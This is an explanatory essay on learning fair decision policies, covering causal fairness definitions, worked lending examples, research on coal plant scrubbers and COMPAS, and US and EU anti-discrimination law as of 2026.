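Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, extend the method to decisions that each affect many people. They ask which American coal plants should have scrubbers, equipment that removes at least 90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide. A lender can approve a woman without affecting any man, but the wind carries a plant's pollution to both rich and poor communities, so no policy can treat one group separately.

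The data cover 459 plants and death rates in 2005 among 2.2 million people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Kim and colleagues compared the poorest quarter of postal areas with the rest and measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups in how much scrubbers would reduce deaths. They estimated that 99% of scrubbers would reduce deaths overall, but poorer areas would benefit less. The fair policy produced a smaller gap than policies that maximized total benefit, but it prevented fewer deaths.

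Past decisions made fairness more expensive. Scrubbers for all the plants would cost about $49 billion. Assuming no scrubbers had been installed, the program found a fair policy for 12% of that sum but not for 10%. The existing scrubbers also represented about 12%, but if they had to stay where they were, a fair policy required 30%.

The fair policies also seem to involve some levelling down. Kim and colleagues say that reaching fairness meant treating less, and that richer areas benefited less as a result. A policy isn't on the Pareto frontier if it leaves out an affordable scrubber that would help both groups. So either the scrubbers that the fair policies left out would have helped only one group, or the program's tolerance let some wasteful policies through.

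Kim and colleagues also tried setting a minimum benefit for the richer areas, equal to what those areas would get if the government spent 20% of the full cost to prevent as many deaths as possible. The program then needed at least 30% of the full cost to find a fair policy, and the gap between rich and poor areas was larger than without the minimum. When they based the minimum on 50% of the full cost, the program needed at least 60%.

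## Defining fairness by how gender affects the decision

Under causal definitions of fairness, an effect of gender on a decision is fair or unfair depending on how it comes about. A lender can compare approval rates or average benefits between women and men without knowing why they differ, but needs to know why to apply a causal definition.

### Routes from gender to a loan decision

Researchers represent these effects with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first would change the second. A simple diagram for a loan might contain three routes:

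- Gender → decision: a loan officer holds women to a stricter standard than men.
- Gender → income → decision: employers pay women less, and the lender favours people with high incomes.
- Gender → career break → decision: more women than men take time off to care for children, and the lender marks down applicants with gaps in their employment.

Path-specific fairness forbids some routes and allows others. It might allow the route through income, because a low income makes a loan harder to repay, and forbid the other two. Counterfactual fairness forbids all three, so a woman must have the same chance of approval as she would have had as a man, with the income and career history she would then have had.

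If only gender and income matter, 17 points of the invented lender's 47-point gap in approval rates come from gender's effect on income, and the other 30 come from gender's direct effect on the decision.

### Learning a policy for a fairer world

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, built path-specific fairness into policy learning. Their main example is a child-welfare hotline whose staff decide which calls need a visit. Race should not affect that decision directly, but it might legitimately affect it indirectly, through behaviour that predicts abuse. Nabi and colleagues leave it to policymakers, legal experts, ethicists and the public to choose which paths to permit.

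They constrain both decisions and outcomes. Write M for the features on a permitted route, such as income, and X for other features, such as age. The forbidden effect on decisions is

E[A(man, M(woman))] − E[A(woman)].

The first term is the approval rate if the lender treated everyone as a man but each person had the income they would have as a woman. The second is the approval rate with those same incomes if the lender treated everyone as a woman. Replacing A with Y gives the forbidden effect on an outcome such as repayment.

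To estimate the effect on decisions, they average each applicant's A multiplied by a weight. A man's weight is

p(M | woman, X) / [p(man | X) · p(M | man, X)],

and a woman's is −1/p(woman | X). At the invented lender, a low-income man gets a weight of 3.75, a high-income man 0.625 and a woman −2.5, so the men's incomes match the women's after weighting. The approved men add up to 600 and the approved women to −300. Dividing the total by 1,000 applicants gives the direct effect of 30 points.

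The method then looks for a "fair world", a statistical model that stays as close as possible to the data while making both forbidden effects zero, or nearly zero. It changes only the models of gender and the permitted features, so the joint distribution becomes

p(X) · p\*(S | X) · p\*(M | S, X) · π(A | X, S, M) · p(Y | A, X, S, M),

where the asterisks mark the changed parts. The program chooses the policy π with the highest average outcome in this distribution. It leaves the last factor alone because a lender doesn't control how borrowers respond to its decisions.

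New applicants still come from the unfair world, so the finished policy can't use their actual gender or income. It either averages over the values these could take in the fair world or replaces them with values drawn at random from that world. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information. Averaging would leave the invented lender with nothing to base a decision on, so the lender would have to treat all applicants alike, even though income was supposed to be a permitted route.

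They also present a proof that the constraints hold in the fair world whatever policy the program chooses. This can't be true of every policy, because a policy that approved all men and no women would have a direct effect of 100 points in any world. Averaging rules out such policies because it stops decisions from depending on gender. But the proof for outcomes also assumes that average outcomes for women and men with the same features stay the same as under the old policy, and a new policy can change them.

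Nabi and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, using three ways to find the best policy. Q-learning predicts the outcome of each possible decision, value search compares candidate rules by weighting past records, and g-estimation models only the difference a decision makes to the outcome.

| Simulated problem | Method | Old policy | Best policy | Best fair policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
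| Two decisions in a row | Q-learning | 4.82 | 7.22 | 6.10 |
| Two decisions in a row | Value search | 4.82 | 7.62 | 6.27 |
| One decision | Q-learning | 0.24 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| One decision | Value search | 0.24 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| One decision | G-estimation | 0.24 | 1.38 | 1.31 |

In the problem with two decisions, the forbidden effect on the outcome was 1.92 before the correction, and the researchers required it to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The fair policies kept just over half of the possible improvement over the old policy, compared with 81% to 94% when there was one decision.

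The real data covered 5,278 defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Nabi and colleagues treated a score of 7 or more, which 28.9% of defendants had, as a decision to detain. Race was the sensitive attribute, and they allowed it to affect decisions through prior convictions. The payoff was −1 for detaining someone, 1 for releasing someone who did not reoffend, and −θ for releasing someone who did. If θ is 3, detaining someone has the higher expected payoff when their chance of reoffending is above 50%.

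For most values of θ, the fair policy had a smaller racial gap in detention than the unrestricted one, but a gap remained, partly because race could still affect decisions through prior convictions. When θ was between 2 and 3, both policies detained fewer people than score-based decisions did, and when θ was above 3, both detained more. An analyst who thought that biased policing had inflated some defendants' records could also block the influence of race through convictions, which would narrow the gap further.

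### A woman and her male counterpart

Counterfactual fairness requires an estimate of what each applicant would have been like as a member of the other group. Suppose female applicants earn 28 on average and male applicants 35 (in thousands), and one woman earns 30. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025), which deals with repeated decisions, makes this calculation possible by assuming additivity. For income, this means

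income = m(S) + U,

where m(S) is the average for the person's gender and U is a personal part that would be the same whatever their gender. This woman earns 2 more than the average woman, so as a man she would earn 35 + 2 = 37. A counterfactually fair lender must give her the same chance of a loan as a man who earns 37. If it approves men who earn at least 38, it must refuse her and approve women who earn at least 31.

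Other assumptions fit the same two averages and can reverse the decision.

| How gender affects income | Her income as a man | Decision if men need 38 |
|---|---|---|
| It shifts every income by 7 | 37 | Refuse |
| It raises men's incomes by 25% | 37.5 | Refuse |
| Everyone keeps their rank, but men's incomes are more spread out | 40 | Approve |
| Only career breaks matter, and she took none | 30 | Refuse |
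| Only career breaks matter, and she took one | 44 | Approve |

The third row follows *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which replaces additivity with the weaker assumption that people keep their rank. If incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 for women and 10 for men, the woman is half a standard deviation above the women's average, so her counterpart is half a standard deviation above the men's. In the last two rows, half of the women took a career break that cost them 14 each, which also produces an average gap of 7.

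A lender can sometimes tell from its records that additivity is wrong, because additivity implies that women's and men's incomes are equally spread out. But it can't tell whether people would keep their rank if their gender were different, since nobody appears in the records as both a woman and a man. The same problem applies to outcomes, for which Bian and colleagues also define a counterfactual version of fairness.

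### What a lender must be able to observe

A lender that knew how each applicant's features would change if their gender were different could still lack the data to make fair decisions. In *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, Huh, Bae and Lee (2026) studied a program that makes decisions one after another and learns from the results. They assume that the program knows every person's counterfactual features and that one formula, with unknown coefficients, predicts outcomes from both actual and counterfactual features. A decision is fair if its expected outcome would be nearly the same for the person and for a counterpart with the counterfactual features. The program observes only the person's actual outcome, not the counterpart's.

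Huh and colleagues prove that this can make learning impossible. A lender's applicants may never have taken career breaks, even though some of the men would have taken one if they had been women. To compare such a man with his female counterpart, the lender needs to know how a break affects repayment, but it can't learn this from its loans because no applicant has taken one. Huh and colleagues construct two worlds that produce identical data whatever the program does, but in which different decisions are fair. In at least one of them, the sum of lost reward and excess unfairness must average at least 1/8 per decision, however long the program runs. Old records wouldn't help either, because they would look the same in both worlds.

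Learning becomes possible if people's actual features, pooled across all the available decisions, vary enough to estimate every coefficient in the formula. Earlier work required that much variation for each decision separately. Under the pooled condition, the total loss over T decisions grows in proportion to T^(2/3) in the hardest cases, so making 1,000 times as many decisions increases the loss only about 100 times. Huh and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. Their method first makes random decisions, then chooses the most rewarding option that the data haven't ruled out as unfair. In two simulations of 10,000 decisions, it violated fairness less than three existing methods did. Some of those methods earned more than the best fair policy, but only by making unfair decisions.

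### Policies that could be better in every respect

Even with perfect knowledge of the counterfactuals, a causally fair policy may have poor results. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college with limited places, whose decision-makers want both more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged group. The decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on who is worth admitting at all, but they may disagree about how much diversity matters. The researchers prove that, for almost every possible population and any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, there is another policy that the college has room for and that all the decision-makers would prefer. Path-specific fairness includes counterfactual fairness as a special case. They prove the same result for two criteria that compare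 applicants with the same potential outcomes.

If no other policy would be better for all of these decision-makers, the policy sets a cut-off for each group. One fairness condition and the limit on places usually determine the cut-offs. The other conditions can then hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would break them. "Almost every" is used here in the same sense as when we say that almost every point on a page lies off a given line.

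The theorem applies only when applicants' values to the college vary smoothly, without large clusters at exactly the same value. For path-specific fairness, a person's actual and counterfactual values must also vary jointly, so that one doesn't determine the other. The additive assumption breaks this condition, since a woman who earns 30 always has a counterpart who earns 37. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if changing group shifted everyone's score by a constant, separate cut-offs that differed by that constant would be fair. They expect such cases to be rare because the effects of race or gender probably differ from person to person.

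A second theorem covers features with a limited number of values, like the invented lender's two income levels. Suppose a woman of either income might have had either income as a man, and vice versa. If the applicants with the highest chance of approval are women, counterfactual fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance of their possible male counterparts. That average can equal the highest chance only if every counterpart has the highest chance, so all men must have it. By the same reasoning, all women must have it too. The only counterfactually fair policy is therefore a lottery in which everyone has the same chance.

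If the invented lender has money for 500 loans, the lottery gives 200 to women and 300 to men and earns 1,500. Approving all 100 high-income women, 150 low-income women and 250 high-income men instead would earn 2,375 and give women 50 more loans. In the researchers' simulation of 100,000 college applicants, counterfactual fairness also led to a lottery. If race had no effect on age and the college knew applicants' ages, the policy could select by age but still not by test score.

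The first theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is, so a fair policy might be only slightly worse than the alternative. It is also worse only according to the preferences listed in the theorem. In the lending example, low-income men get 100 loans under the lottery and none under the alternative. Someone who thinks gender shouldn't influence a decision, whatever the results, could reasonably prefer the lottery. The alternative may also need different cut-offs for women and men, which a lender may not be allowed to use.

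### Whether gender is a separate cause

All of these methods treat gender as something we could change while leaving other things as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake. They discuss a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it disappeared within departments. A standard causal diagram therefore separates a direct effect of sex from an effect through choice of department.

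To separate them, an analyst has to assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a distinct mechanism that could change without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of being Catholic, so it makes little sense to measure the effect of Catholicism without it. They argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as the association of mathematics with men, are likewise part of what sex means socially.

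A similar argument applies to career breaks. If being expected to look after children is part of what it means to be a woman in a society, an effect of gender that excludes career breaks is not the effect of gender as people there experience it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead propose diagrams of what makes up a social category. People could then debate which ways of acting on that category are wrong.

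Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, has answered earlier attacks on modularity by arguing that a change can be well defined even if nobody can carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that their objection isn't a practical one. Taking a hydrogen atom away from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties, so removing the atom can't show how water would behave with one atom fewer.

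Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and point to the narrower question of what happens when a decision-maker's perception of someone changes. An experimenter can change the name on an application, as the researchers in Turkey changed the applicant's gender on the same file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments make the same mistake about what sex is, but they accept that we can change what a decision-maker believes about one person and observe the response. That is enough to detect a lender that treats the same file differently under a woman's name, regardless of what sex is. Their objection is much more serious for counterfactual fairness, which requires working out a whole alternative life for every applicant.

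### Reducing disparities without declaring routes unfair

In "Pragmatic Fairness", Gultchin and colleagues avoid the question by never hypothetically changing anyone's gender. They take the world as it is and ask how far the available decisions can reduce a disparity in outcomes, without classifying routes as fair or unfair. Nabi and colleagues instead plan for a world without the forbidden effects.

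They split the average outcome for people of gender s with features x who receive decision a into three parts:

f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x).

No decision can change f. The decision's effect has two parts: h, which is the same for both genders, and g, which differs between them. The first requirement, called moderation breaking, limits the difference between the genders' average values of g. It suits cases where the disparity is illegitimate.

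The split between h and g isn't unique, and the choice changes whom the invented lender can approve. A loan is worth 4 to a low-income woman and 0 to a low-income man, and 8 to a high-income woman and 6 to a high-income man. If the men's gains count as the common part h, then g is the extra 4 or 2 that women gain, and the lender can equalize it only by refusing every woman. If the women's gains count as the common part instead, the lender has to refuse every man. If everything goes into g, the requirement becomes equal average benefit. Gultchin and colleagues mention this last case as a potential failure of their program but did not observe it in their tests.

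Their other requirement, equal benefit, requires the improvement over the old policy to have the same distribution in each group. This preserves existing differences, which may be deliberate, such as tax advantages for working mothers. Nobody experiences both policies, so the program can only calculate limits on how the improvements are distributed. To do so, it assumes that outcomes under the two policies follow a joint bell curve among people with the same features.

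The tests of moderation breaking used New York City schools, with simulated funding decisions and outcomes, and a programme of childcare and home visits for premature babies. With a strict limit, the new policy gave majority-white schools less funding than other schools, and white mothers' children fewer days of care than other children. Relaxing the limit raised the average outcome, but most of the gain went to the majority-white schools and the white mothers' children. Even with the strict limit, the average was higher than under the old policy.

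Requiring equal benefit, which was tested only on the schools, barely lowered average outcomes. However, only 7% of the schools were majority-white, and their estimated outcomes were unusually high, perhaps because the weighting method works poorly with so few records.

Gultchin and colleagues accept that their approach can't correct biased mechanisms that the decision-maker doesn't control. A lender using it could change who gets a loan but would have to take women's lower pay as given. They also don't think every disparity needs to be corrected. If a hospital can only give or withhold a treatment, they see no clear reason to consider differences in recovery between groups instead of saving as many lives as possible.

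## What happens when a lending rule may or may not use gender

Most methods for learning a fair policy require the gender of past applicants, and some also require the gender of each new applicant. A lender can collect gender data, use it to train or test a policy, or use it to decide individual applications. Only the last allows two applicants with otherwise identical files to get different decisions because of their gender.

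| Method | Gender in training or testing | Gender in deciding a case |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the gender column | No | No |
| Exploratory loans by lottery, with the same odds for everyone | No | No |
| Comparing approval rates or average benefit | Yes | No |
| Relabelling or reweighting past decisions | Yes | No |
| Propensity weighting to learn a gender-blind rule | Yes | No |
| FairPol with action fairness | Yes | No |
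| Separate cut-offs, including trees based on ranks within each gender | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness based on each applicant's counterpart | Yes | Yes |

Every method with a "yes" requires the lender to collect or infer gender data. Counterfactual fairness needs gender at the time of the decision because the lender can't work out what a woman would have earned as a man without knowing she is a woman.

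### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as gender. A cut-off of 90% for women and 80% for men is disparate treatment, and so is the reverse, because the law protects men too. A lender cannot defend such a rule by showing that gender helps to predict repayment.

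Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that harms one group disproportionately without an adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case. In a typical case, the plaintiff must show that a particular policy causes the disparity, and the defendant must then show that the policy serves a legitimate need. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that serves the same need with less disparity.

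Until 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gave the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft. The requirement might exclude more women than men, but it would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

The invented lender applies a rule of this kind when a default costs it 60. It lends only to people with high incomes, who make up 25% of women and 67% of men. Everyone faces the same rule, so there is no disparate treatment unless the lender chose it to exclude women. A disparate-impact claim would also be hard to win, because income predicts repayment. The cheap way to equalize approval rates treats low-income women and men differently, which is disparate treatment. Equalizing them without using gender costs the lender 89% of its profit.

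A plaintiff would therefore need a better feature, such as a record of rent payments, that identifies which people with low incomes are likely to repay. Testing whether a model with that feature narrows the gap requires data that include gender.

### How leaving gender out can hurt women

Deleting gender from discriminatory records can push women's approval rate below its level under the old policy, as it did for the invented lender. Leaving gender out can also hurt women when the lender has complete and accurate data on repayment.

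Suppose a default costs the invented lender 45, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 82%. Low-income women repay 85% of the time and low-income men 75%. If the lender uses gender, it approves these women and refuses these men. If it can't use gender, it has only the average repayment rate for low-income applicants, 81%, so it refuses them all. The 300 women lose 1,200 in total, the lender loses about a sixth of its profit, and no man gains anything.

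Leaving gender out harms women in this example only when a default costs between about 43 and 57. At slightly different payoffs, such as the original default cost of 40, it helps low-income men instead. If women were more likely to default than men with the same income, leaving gender out could protect women.

Real lenders have data on many more features, some of which are proxies for gender. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a large US fintech platform, notes that lending algorithms leave out race and gender to comply with the law but can still favour certain groups.

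Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested the effect of such laws on a realistic scale. They took a large public dataset from a global fintech lender that makes loans other than mortgages, and trained models on it as a lender would have to under different laws. Kelley and colleagues compared three legal regimes:

- The lender may collect gender and use it as a feature in the model.
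- The lender may collect gender but may not use it as a feature.
- The lender may not collect gender at all.

Prohibiting the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. Machine-learning models produced less discrimination and higher profit than logistic regression. In logistic regression, leaving out gender causes discrimination by distorting the weights on features correlated with it. In the machine-learning models, the discrimination came mainly from changes in how the program constructed and selected features without gender.

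In the second regime, a lender that has gender data can intervene during training without giving the model a gender feature. Kelley and colleagues balanced the numbers of women and men in the training data, and also considered gender when choosing the model's settings. Both methods reduced discrimination but lowered accuracy and profit by varying amounts. Estimating each applicant's gender from other features reduced discrimination further and slightly raised profit, though a regulator might see little difference between using estimated gender and using gender itself.

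In *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, Ovchinnikov (2022) concludes that lenders should be able to use responsibly collected data on protected traits and that the laws need updating. The study is good evidence that banning the use of gender can backfire, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because it simulates only one lender. The result should also depend on women being more likely to repay than otherwise similar men. The simulation can't show whether the women the lender refused would have repaid.

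### What US lenders may collect

Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's sex or considering it in any aspect of a credit decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide to the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists limits on collecting protected information alongside rules on self-testing and required monitoring data. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants their sex so that regulators can check for discrimination. Other lenders may ask as part of a self-test of their compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

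A company that makes ordinary personal loans therefore usually has no gender column in its data, and it can't apply most of the methods in the table without inferring gender, for example from first names. Errors in these inferences tend to hide disparities. If the inferred gender were wrong for 10% of women and 10% of men, the invented lender's historical gap in approval rates would look like 37 points instead of 47.

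Lenders to small firms will have more data because Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires them to collect and report information on credit applications from businesses, including whether women own the business. In 2026, the CFPB revised the rule that implements Section 1071 and set a compliance date of January 1, 2028. The revision removed prices and reasons for refusal from the required data, so an analyst could compare approval rates for women's and men's firms but couldn't use these data to detect higher interest rates like those that Italian women paid.

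### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and effective since July 21, removed disparate impact from the regulation. The regulation had recognized disparate-impact claims since 1977 under the name "effects test", but it now states that the Act does not recognize them.

The legal dispute is over whether the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers unintended effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that antidiscrimination laws allow disparate-impact claims when their text refers to the consequences of actions and such claims fit the law's purpose. The CFPB finds no such language in the Act, which makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" sex and other traits. It argues that the effects test rested entirely on congressional committee reports.

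Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used the same phrase in *Griggs* to describe disparate impact. They also pointed out that punitive damages under the Act depend partly on whether the violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. One federal appeals court has held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims and two others have assumed it, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The CFPB acknowledges that courts have the final say on what a statute means, so the new rule doesn't guarantee lenders protection from private lawsuits.

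The rule removes a reason to test for unequal effects, and it may make testing harder. The self-test exception covers checks on compliance with the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, it is less clear that a lender may ask about gender to test for it. A few commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders could use statistical techniques, such as inferring protected traits, to check their compliance.

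The consequences for constrained training could be greater. The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability may lead lenders to consider prohibited traits when they develop their policies, and that this is contrary to the Act's purposes. FairPol, relabelling and reweighting all use gender at that stage, even though the finished rule doesn't. The official commentary, as quoted by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), also still prohibits some neutral criteria. A neutral criterion counts as disparate treatment if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected trait.

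That wording covers a bank that penalises career breaks to avoid lending to women. It might also cover a bank that gives extra weight to a feature because that raises women's approval rate. A lender that uses gender only to correct its estimates, and then picks the most profitable gender-blind rule, has a better defence, since it isn't trying to favour anyone. But it still considers gender while developing the policy, and the law on this point is unsettled.

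### Programmes reserved for women

Regulation B used to let for-profit lenders treat women differently through special purpose credit programmes. These programmes were for people who probably wouldn't get credit under the lender's usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. The lender needed a written plan that identified the people it aimed to help. It could require participants to share a trait such as gender, and it could ask applicants about that trait. The invented lender could have used such a programme to make exploratory loans to low-income women and learn how often they repay.

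Under the 2026 rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use sex, race, colour or national origin as the shared trait. On August 25, seven federal agencies also withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged these programmes (NCUA, 2026). A lender can still explore by offering loans to low-income applicants of both genders. If the invented lender chose among them by a lottery with equal odds, about two fifths of its exploratory loans would go to low-income men, a group it loses money on.

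### Other agencies and a lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against many lenders that are not banks, adopted a similar position on August 7, 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* commits the agency to bringing no more disparate-impact cases of any kind. The statement cites a Justice Department opinion of June 12 that the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. The FTC will continue to bring disparate-treatment cases under the Act.

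The FTC argues that nearly every policy affects some groups more than others, so a company that fears disparate-impact claims can protect itself only by balancing its results between groups, for example by equalizing approval rates, which the FTC considers discriminatory. The agency is therefore unlikely to investigate a lender whose neutral rule produces a large gap, but it could investigate one that trains its policy to close the gap. The FTC also criticizes a common method of inferring race from surnames and addresses, partly because of its high error rates for minorities. Lenders and regulators use such methods because they lack direct data on race. The FTC's statement isn't binding on the public and doesn't override state law.

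On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in a federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging the removal of the disparate impact (effects) test, the limits on special purpose programmes and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A victory could restore that test and let lenders reopen programmes for women. Until the courts decide, a lender has reason to record why it chose its model and which alternatives it tried, since it might later have to justify that choice.

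### Home loans and state law

The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court decision. The housing department is among the agencies that have stepped back from disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026), but private plaintiffs can still sue. Mortgage lenders therefore have a legal reason to test their policies for disparate impact, and they have the gender data to do so.

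State laws may also apply to other loans. In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, declared in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that unjustified disparate impacts remain unlawful under civil rights laws and that federal agencies cannot rewrite those laws. They recommend that organizations collect data as one way to make sure their policies are fair. A personal lender that follows this advice still has to comply with Regulation B's limits on asking about sex.

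A state might therefore ask a national lender why it kept a rule that excluded so many women when a less harmful one was available, while a federal agency might ask whether the lender used gender to find the alternative. A gender-blind rule that is also more accurate than the old one would be the easiest to defend to both.

California's Fair Lending Examination Act became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 801* (2026). It requires the state's financial regulator to examine the banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders under its authority at least once every four years for compliance with nondiscrimination laws on mortgage lending. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the federal retreat from such examinations as a reason for the bill. The examinations make it more likely that someone outside a mortgage lender will test the results of its learned policy. The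 act doesn't extend them to personal loans.

### Gender in European Union law

EU Directive 2004/113/EC, on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services, prohibits both kinds of discrimination under the names "direct" and "indirect". Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A European lender therefore has a legal reason to check whether an income cut-off excludes more women than necessary.

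The directive leaves little room for using gender to decide individual cases, even when gender is an accurate predictor. It originally let member states exempt insurers that had statistics to justify charging women and men different premiums. The EU's Court of Justice struck down this exemption in the *Test-Achats* case in 2011, and since December 21, 2012 insurers have had to ignore gender when they price new contracts. The case concerned insurance, but a lender would be relying on the same kind of statistical argument if it approved low-income women and refused low-income men because the women repay more often. The directive does allow member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, so a loan programme for women may be lawful where national law provides for one.

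European lenders can collect gender data more easily than American lenders that make personal loans. The General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data on race, health, religion and some other traits, but not gender. A lender still needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for collecting gender data, and testing a model for discrimination is a plausible purpose.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires testing. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Lenders must also assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties are hard to fulfil for gender without gender data. The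 Act doesn't specify which fairness criterion a lender should use, and it doesn't permit separate cut-offs that the directive would forbid.

The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Whether a lender already has to meet them depends on whether that proposal was adopted, but the directive's ban on direct and indirect discrimination applies either way.

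## The moral case for constraining decisions and its critics

A lender that knows which policies are lawful still has to decide how much profit to give up for fairness and which definition of fairness to adopt. The definitions rest on different moral arguments, and critics reject some of them.

### Decisions and scores

The case for putting fairness into the policy itself rests on two premises. The first is that fairness concerns how people share benefits and burdens. The second is that a score alone gives nobody a benefit or a burden, since the same score can lead to a loan or a refusal depending on the lender's cut-off. If both premises are right, a fairness requirement should apply to the decision. Someone who sees the loan itself as the benefit would then choose action fairness, while someone who cares about what the loan does for the borrower would choose value fairness.

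A score may also measure the wrong thing. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agency that offers free rides to the people most likely to miss an appointment. Those people would not necessarily turn up if they had a ride.

But the second premise is too strong. Accurate scores are usually necessary for fair decisions, though not sufficient. A credit bureau sells the same score to many lenders, so a woman whose score is wrongly low may lose loans from all of them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention gender-blind risk scores that overestimate women's chance of reoffending, which may lead courts to detain more women.

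### Adding to an earlier injustice

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that decision-makers have a duty not to compound an earlier injustice, even if somebody else committed it. Suppose the low-income women who apply to the invented lender earn little because employers underpaid them for being women. If a default costs the lender 60, it refuses all 300 of them for their low incomes, so the pay discrimination also deprives them of a loan.

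Nabi and colleagues similarly worry that, in policy learning, a program that maximizes an outcome may maintain or reinforce the unfair influence of race or gender. They distinguish bias already in the records from bias a new rule would introduce, and argue that a learner has to deal with both.

The duty supports causal definitions of fairness because it depends on why a woman has a low income, which a requirement of equal approval rates ignores. It would forbid gender from affecting the lending decision through unequal pay, but it might allow an effect through a free choice to work fewer hours.

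A lender could reply that the employers should compensate for the harm they did. But the duty only requires the lender not to add to that harm, and lending to all 300 women would lose the lender only 150 and gain the women 1,200. The duty is harder to apply if low pay has made borrowing dangerous. If these women repaid only 70% of the time, a loan would leave each of them worse off by 2 on average, so approving them could also compound the injustice. The lender would have to offer different terms, such as a smaller loan. It would also need to know why their incomes were low, which its files don't record.

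### What differences in the records mean

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability to repay, from the recorded evidence, such as her credit history. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the lender has to assume something about how it relates to the evidence.

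One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records accurately reflect everyone's ability. Another, "we're all equal", is that women and men as groups have much the same ability. If so, any large gap between the two groups in the records must come from the way people produced the records.

Suppose women's recorded scores average 10 points less than men's, and both groups' scores are equally spread out. The records would look the same whether the groups' real abilities are equal or women's ability is 10 points lower on average. If abilities are equal, a woman needs an ability of 60 to reach a recorded cut-off of 50, while a man needs 50. The lender can correct this by approving both groups at the same rate. But if women's ability really is lower, equal approval rates would mean approving women with an ability of 40 and refusing men with 49.

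Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption requires its own method. If the records are accurate, treating similar files similarly is fair, which supports a gender-blind rule. Equalizing approval rates would then be unfair. If the groups are equal, equal approval rates prevent discrimination. If the records exaggerate the differences between groups, treating similar files similarly carries that distortion into the decisions.

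A lender can partly test these assumptions by making exploratory loans. If women repay more often than men with the same recorded score, the score probably understates women's ability to repay. But even complete repayment data wouldn't show whether women and men would be equally able to repay in a society without unequal pay. Friedler and colleagues allow for a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't. Repayment data can't confirm or refute that reading, because it is a moral view about which differences should count.

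### When past injustice justifies equal approval rates

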